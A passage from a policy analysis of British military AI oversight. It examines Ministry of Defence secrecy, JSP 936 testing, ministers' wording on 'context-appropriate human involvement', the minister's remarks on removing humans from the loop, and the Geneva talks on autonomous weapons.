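The group also took the ministry to a tribunal after the ministry stopped releasing statistics it had provided for more than a decade. Drone Wars UK's *Challenging increased secrecy around Britain’s military programmes* says the ministry had confirmed that none of its past disclosures to the group caused harm. Officials argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed the situation. That change could justify withholding information that used to be harmless, but it does not explain why every category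 of statistics the ministry used to release has become dangerous.

MPs meet similar resistance. When one asked in February 2026 about the scope of an AI project for cyber defence, Pollard replied that the ministry does not routinely comment in detail on AI projects. Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Warfare* (2026) records his explanation that such details could reveal sensitive capabilities. That concern is a good reason to keep a system's weaknesses secret, but it is a poor reason to withhold the number of AI weapons ministers have approved.

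#### Inquiries in Parliament

The Commons Defence Committee said in its 2025 report on military AI that it had left out autonomous weapons because a Lords committee had covered them in December 2023. Avoiding duplication was reasonable at the time, but the Lords inquiry came before JSP 936, the defence review and the Digital Targeting Web, so it could not examine how the current checks work.

Parliament has since returned to the subject. An informal group of MPs and peers discussed AI-enabled weapons in September 2025, and the speakers included a professor of military ethics and the head of a defence software company (All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in Military and Defence* (2026)). The Defence Committee also heard about the targeting web from Sir Richard Barrons in July 2026. Neither session could replace an inquiry that follows one weapon through its risk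 rating, tests and approvals.

#### Finding out who was harmed

The ministry also needs to know the results of an attack. JSP 936 requires staff to monitor whether an AI system still performs acceptably. A drone's data might show that it hit its intended vehicle, but investigators would need other evidence to learn that the vehicle was civilian or that someone nearby had died.

The air war against Islamic State shows the gap in the ministry's records that Overton criticises. Until at least 2023, the ministry acknowledged only one civilian death from the thousands of weapons British aircraft had fired in Iraq and Syria. Careful targeting may have kept the number low, but aerial cameras can miss people inside buildings. If investigators do not search on the ground for civilian deaths, a faulty recognition model may appear to work well.

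### Would more checks be worth the cost?

The ministry's best argument is that it already has checks at every stage and adapts them to the risk. Pollard told Parliament in April 2026 that it applies "rigorous" procurement, assurance and governance processes (Parallel Parliament). In its 2025 report, the ministry concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. It also said that new, risky or contentious uses may need approval from very senior people, and that teams and companies had welcomed its flexible approach.

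JSP 936 supports much of this case. Under its rules, staff must stop using a system that operates outside acceptable limits, and some assurance problems are serious enough to rule out AI altogether. But the ministry's report bases its conclusion about governance on statements from the ministry's own organisations. It also describes responsible AI as being at a "formative stage", with work to turn policy into practical guidance still under way. The report does not give the number of weapons assessed, sent back for changes or rejected, so outsiders cannot check whether the process works.

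Cole and Wilkinson propose mandatory testing and more transparency about how the government uses military AI. Testing is already compulsory under JSP 936, although staff can adapt requirements that an AI application cannot meet. Parliament could legally require a minimum set of tests, or require someone outside the project to carry them out. Tests of the searching drone should include civilian traffic, a lost radio link and an operator handling the maximum number of reports.

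Independent testers would need skilled staff whom the ministry already struggles to find, and soldiers might wait weeks for an update that could protect them. An emergency procedure could let a senior commander use an update for a short period before testing is complete, with tighter limits on where the drone may attack. The commander would have to record the reason and complete the tests afterwards.

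Published reports should leave out details an enemy could exploit. If the ministry revealed that a drone stops attacking when it detects a bus, enemy troops might park buses beside their tanks. The ministry could safely publish yearly totals, such as how many weapons received each risk rating, how many updates needed new approval and how often staff relaxed a requirement. In a small programme even those totals might reveal exploitable details, so the ministry could combine the figures for several types of weapon.

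Totals cannot show whether a particular drone gives its operator enough control. The ministry's witness suggested at the tribunal that selected MPs could oversee the ministry's work "behind closed doors". Drone Wars UK called this a backward step, and it would be if private briefings replaced public answers. If the ministry gave both, MPs with security clearance could read the test results and legal advice for a weapon such as Project NYX and ask how long its operator has to reject a target.

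## Who says the wording is being stretched, and how does the government answer?

Ministers have continued to promise context-appropriate human involvement since the 2025 defence review, and in one written answer they applied the promise to more systems than the 2022 policy covers. The dispute is over what the promise still rules out. It intensified in May 2026, when the armed forces minister, Al Carns, said Britain must be able to take the human out of the loop.

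### The record since June 2025

Four weeks after the review came out, the Labour MP Markus Campbell-Savours asked in the Commons whether the regulations on autonomous weapons were adequate. According to Hansard's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Luke Pollard replied that Britain would always comply with the regulations and the law of armed conflict. When Campbell-Savours then asked what ministers were doing to prevent harm from these weapons, Pollard promised to respect Britain's legal obligations and "the values of the society that we serve", but did not mention human involvement. In 2023 James Cartlidge had answered a similar question with the 2022 wording and the assurance about fully autonomous weapons.

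The phrase appeared again in two written answers in 2026. On 4 February, replying to a question about AI in targeting, Pollard wrote for the Ministry of Defence (2026) that "any system used in support of targeting requires context-appropriate human involvement". On 23 April, he answered a question about whether the armed forces could legally require AI companies under contract to carry out fully autonomous lethal operations. According to Parallel Parliament, he replied that the ministry does not compel companies outside contracts and "explicitly rules out the development or use of autonomous capabilities" without such involvement.

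| Wording of 2022 or 2024 | Pollard's written answers of 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Context-appropriate human involvement" | The same phrase in both | None |
| Covers "weapons which identify, select and attack targets" | "Any system used in support of targeting" (February); "autonomous capabilities" (April) | Wider |
| Involvement must result in "meaningful human control" | "Robust human judgement" (February) | Neither answer contains "meaningful" or "control" |
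| No degree of autonomy removes human responsibility | Responsibility for using force "cannot be delegated to machines" (February) | Same idea in new words |
| "No intention of developing" fully autonomous weapons | "Explicitly rules out" capabilities without human involvement (April) | Slightly firmer |
| A person could supervise the weapon or set its limits | Neither option appears | Missing |

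The most important difference is that Pollard's February answer applies the same standard to ASGARD's decision software, which the 2022 sentence leaves out. A written answer carries less weight than a published policy, and officials could say he was only summarising. But MPs can now quote the answer and ask where people are involved in ASGARD.

The omission of "meaningful" is probably less serious than it looks, because both answers were short and the ministry has not withdrawn the 2024 texts that contain the word. If the next edition of JSP 936 also left it out, that would be a real change.

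The ministry also still gives its assurance about fully autonomous weapons, according to its critics. In late summer 2026, Drone Wars' *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) described the UK as denying that it is working on lethal autonomous weapons. Earlier that year, Drone Wars had complained that the ministry continued to deny any intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon. Pollard did not use the words "fully autonomous" in his April answer, although the question did. But the government's 2024 definition is based on human involvement, so his answer gives nearly the same assurance. It is slightly firmer than a denial of intention, because a government can change its intentions without contradicting itself.

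British diplomats have said less. In the UK government's *Statement by the United Kingdom* (2025), a speech to a UN committee that October, Sarah Macrory spent one line on autonomous weapons, saying that the expert group in Geneva had made "significant progress". The following month, in a working paper for a Geneva meeting, the UK government (2025) called the draft known as the rolling text the group's "best opportunity" to fulfil its mandate. Neither document mentions human control, but the omission probably doesn't mean much, because both also cover many other weapons, including landmines.

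Britain revealed more by choosing not to join a September 2025 statement in which 42 states, including France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, declared the draft ready for formal negotiations. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* points out that Britain stayed out even though it calls the Geneva talks its preferred forum. The government may have objected to the timing more than the content, since it wrote in its working paper that the existing mandate "allows good time". Asked in November 2025 whether he supported treaty negotiations, the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty called the Geneva group the appropriate forum (Parallel Parliament).

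The Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran also left out the phrase in October 2026. She promised to promote the "safe, legal and ethical" use of military AI in a written answer on its regulation, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Armed Conflict* (2026). In November, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), governments in Geneva agreed to start discussing rules for autonomous weapons. No British statement from that conference on human control had been found by early December.

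### The government's case for a standard that varies

After a drone industry summit in Riga, Carns told the Financial Times (*UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*) that there "must be a human in the loop", but that Britain must be able to remove that person "when required". He also said that some British missiles can already "fly forward and identify targets and strike them". He insisted that all this was consistent with government policy.

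The Financial Times described ministers as re-examining the principle that humans should always choose the targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) later reported that British officials were considering lifting such a requirement. However, British policy has never contained one. In 2022 the ministry accepted control through preset limits and wrote that real-time supervision "may act as an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". The Bishop of Oxford noticed that line within three months and asked for an assurance that people would supervise weapons at the point of any decision to take a life, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022).

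The government therefore answers the charge of stretching by saying it always meant the standard's requirements to vary with circumstances. A new weapon or enemy changes those circumstances, but the standard stays the same. Carns is right about the policy on this point. When he said there must be a human in the loop, he promised more than the ministry ever has, but his second remark returned to its actual position.

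The newspaper also reported that some officials want human *involvement* to be optional, which would be a much bigger change. A commander who sets a drone's area, targets and search time is involved even though nobody is in the loop. If involvement were optional, the commander could release the drone without setting any of these, and the ministry would have to delete "must" from its policy. The newspaper did not name the officials, and it may have meant only that they do not want a person to approve every attack.

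International lawyers told the Financial Times that no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. One of them, Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, warned that doing so could still put "significant pressure" on the legal rules about responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians. So even if Carns is right about the policy, what he recommends may be hard to do lawfully.

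The main weakness in the government's case is that officials can lower a standard that varies with context by pointing to a change in context. For example, the ministry might require a pilot to watch every drone attack near a certain kind of road, then two years later accept preset limits instead because jamming has got worse. The jamming makes supervision harder, but it does not reduce the danger to civilians, because just as many families use the road. Sometimes the right response is to call off the attack, and the government has not explained how officials should recognise those cases.

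### Does the standard forbid anything?

In 2022, Article 36 complained that the military was in effect telling the public "leave it to us". In 2026, Drone Wars called the wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness" and said nobody could know how it would work in practice. The campaigners argue that if a missile, a searching drone and a network for choosing targets can all meet the standard, it does not constrain any of them.

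But a flexible rule can still forbid a great deal, even when it can't be reduced to a single number. Drivers, for example, have to choose a speed that is safe for the conditions. Fifty miles an hour may be fine on a clear main road but reckless past a school at home time.

The British standard also forbids some weapons everywhere. For example, it rules out an armed drone that receives only a general order, such as to weaken the enemy's supplies, and then decides where to go, how long to search and what counts as a target. Nobody would be supervising the drone or setting its limits, so it would fail the standard even if all its attacks were lawful.

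This example is uncomfortably close to the government's old definition of an autonomous system, which Enemark criticised for covering only the AI of the future. That kind of AI is now less distant. In the 2026 investment plan, ministers described a Digital Warfighter Group that would deploy "digital and conventional war fighters on operations side-by-side". Drone Wars reports that this includes agentic AI, which plans and carries out steps towards a broad goal, and calls the idea extremely worrying. The agents may only do low-risk work such as sorting reports, but the British standard would forbid an agent that chose targets and launched weapons on a general order alone.

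Whether the ministry could accept a simpler weapon depends on where it would be used. The Ukrainian Saker Scout drone can find and strike infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment, according to the Financial Times. JSP 936 allows a list of target types as one of the limits on a weapon. But a list that long rules out very little on a battlefield, and it may not protect civilians if it includes trucks they also drive. The ministry could reject such a drone for use near a town but accept it over a trench line with no civilians nearby.

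The standard does rule out some weapons, so the campaigners are wrong if they mean that it forbids nothing. Even Article 36 welcomed the government's recognition in 2022 that there is a limit to what machines should be allowed to do. But the standard is clearest about weapons such as drones that choose their own war aims, which few commanders would want because they would also endanger their own side. The ministry decides where the limit is for the weapons that commanders do want.

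The comparison with driving helps the campaigners here. The police and the courts, not the driver, have the final say on whether a driver's speed was safe, and published judgments show other drivers what to expect. But the Ministry of Defence applies its standard to its own weapons and does not publish the results.

The government replies that a single threshold would be wrong in most settings, but the ministry could still publish a few hypothetical cases. One should describe a plausible weapon that a commander might want but the ministry would refuse. If officials cannot think of such a weapon, the campaigners have a stronger argument than the government admits.

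### Does an enemy without rules change Britain's duties?

Carns justified taking people out of the loop by saying that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". In a London lecture in December 2025, a senior British military official warned that adversaries would probably use autonomous weapons in any conflict and that machines were "already hunting humans" in Ukraine. Some of the practitioners RUSI interviewed went further and doubted the need for rigorous legal and ethical checks when fighting an enemy that ignores the rules.

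In the Commons, Campbell-Savours quoted the defence review's warning that Britain's competitors are unlikely to follow common ethical standards, and took it as a reason to ask for more protection against harm. Pollard agreed with him that Britain should keep its standards. Carns did not say Britain should abandon them, but he treated the enemy's indifference to them as a reason for needing less human approval.

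Under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I, an enemy's violations do not release a country from its duties towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it reserved a narrow right to take otherwise forbidden measures against an enemy that deliberately attacked civilians. It could do so only to make the enemy stop, after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. The reservation would not cover measures taken to keep up with a faster enemy.

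British policy is different, because ministers may change it for any reason they can defend, including what the enemy does. But Carns's argument does not separate what an enemy's weapons can do from whether the enemy has scruples, and only the first is a good reason to change how people control a weapon. If a missile will reach a ship in ten seconds, the crew may have to let a machine fire, even if the enemy obeys every rule. An enemy that bombs schools with slow, easily stopped drones has no scruples, but its drones leave British officers plenty of time to check their own targets.

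The practitioners are right that safeguards have drawbacks. Suppose a British officer takes a minute to check a target. That delay makes little difference if an enemy gun stays in place for ten minutes after it is found, but it lets a rocket launcher that drives away 45 seconds after firing escape and fire again, perhaps at British soldiers. The delay therefore matters mostly for targets that appear briefly. British policy already lets commanders deal with those by setting limits in advance where the surroundings are suitable, so they do not need to drop the checks on other targets.

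Weak safeguards can also harm the side that uses them. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed another theory, that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly because of Russian jamming. Nobody has publicly established this. If the theory is right, unrestrained enemy jamming is a reason for tighter limits, because it can cause drones to hit their owner's allies. Restricting drones to a set area might not be enough, since a drone whose navigation is jammed may be unable to detect which country it is in.

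At least one senior officer sees human judgement as a strength rather than something that slows forces down. In the UK government's *Chief of Defence Staff speech at London Tech Week*, the head of the armed forces mentioned AI "enabling autonomous systems to decide and act in complex environments", but he also said that people's judgement and expertise "provide our warfighting edge". If he is right about that, an army that gives up human judgement because its enemy has done so may be giving up an advantage.

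### Do the words matter if practice changes?

Some analysts want Britain to have military AI, but with firmer rules. Cole and Wilkinson see opportunities to develop it responsibly, but warn that without mandatory testing and more openness, rapid investment "may undermine the security it is supposed to deliver". RUSI's researchers support faster targeting and ask for clear frameworks for human control.

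A witness told the Lords committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the government had "made a good start" and that its phrase might gain some traction internationally. That prediction now looks good, whether or not Britain had much to do with it, because the rolling text in Geneva has included the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control". The draft is more demanding than Britain's 2022 wording, because a person can be involved in an attack without controlling it. Since 2024 Britain has said that involvement must result in meaningful control, so it could adopt the stronger phrase at home without changing its stated position.

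These analysts worry less about openly autonomous weapons than about human oversight that exists only for show. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) told the UN expert group that vague terms would lead to oversight that is "appropriate" only in name, with a human who makes the weapon look lawful but cannot stop its mistakes. GCSP wanted people to have the "contextual understanding and cognitive and physical capacity to critically engage" with what a system suggests or does.

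That is a much clearer test than the British one. A supervisor with three seconds for each attack would fail it, but so might the crew of a ship under missile attack. Any commander whose drone is out of contact would also fail, because the commander cannot engage with what the drone is doing. The government could not accept the test for every weapon without giving up preset limits altogether. A workable version would apply the test at the last moment when a person can change the outcome. For the searching drone, that is the launch, when the commander should understand the area well enough to question the plan and have enough time to do so.

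If practice is slipping, unchanged wording could even make matters worse. If the ministry deleted "must" from its policy, MPs would notice and there would be a debate, but they would not notice if a project team decided that three seconds was long enough to judge a target. Ministers could still truthfully say that the policy had not changed.

But the wording still puts some pressure on the people who use it. Carns felt the need to say that his view was consistent with the policy, which would have been unnecessary if there were no policy. Pollard's February answer is also hard to reconcile with the "human by exception" slogan that RUSI found a month later in the ministry's slides for companies. If every system that supports targeting needs context-appropriate human involvement, the ministry should be able to explain how a person who steps in only in unusual cases provides it.

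MPs could ask Pollard's department what an officer must look at before approving a target that ASGARD's software has recommended, and how many targets that officer may handle in an hour. The department could answer for one setting, such as tanks in open country, without committing to a number for every other setting. If it replied only that the answer depends on the context, the campaigners would have good evidence for their complaint.
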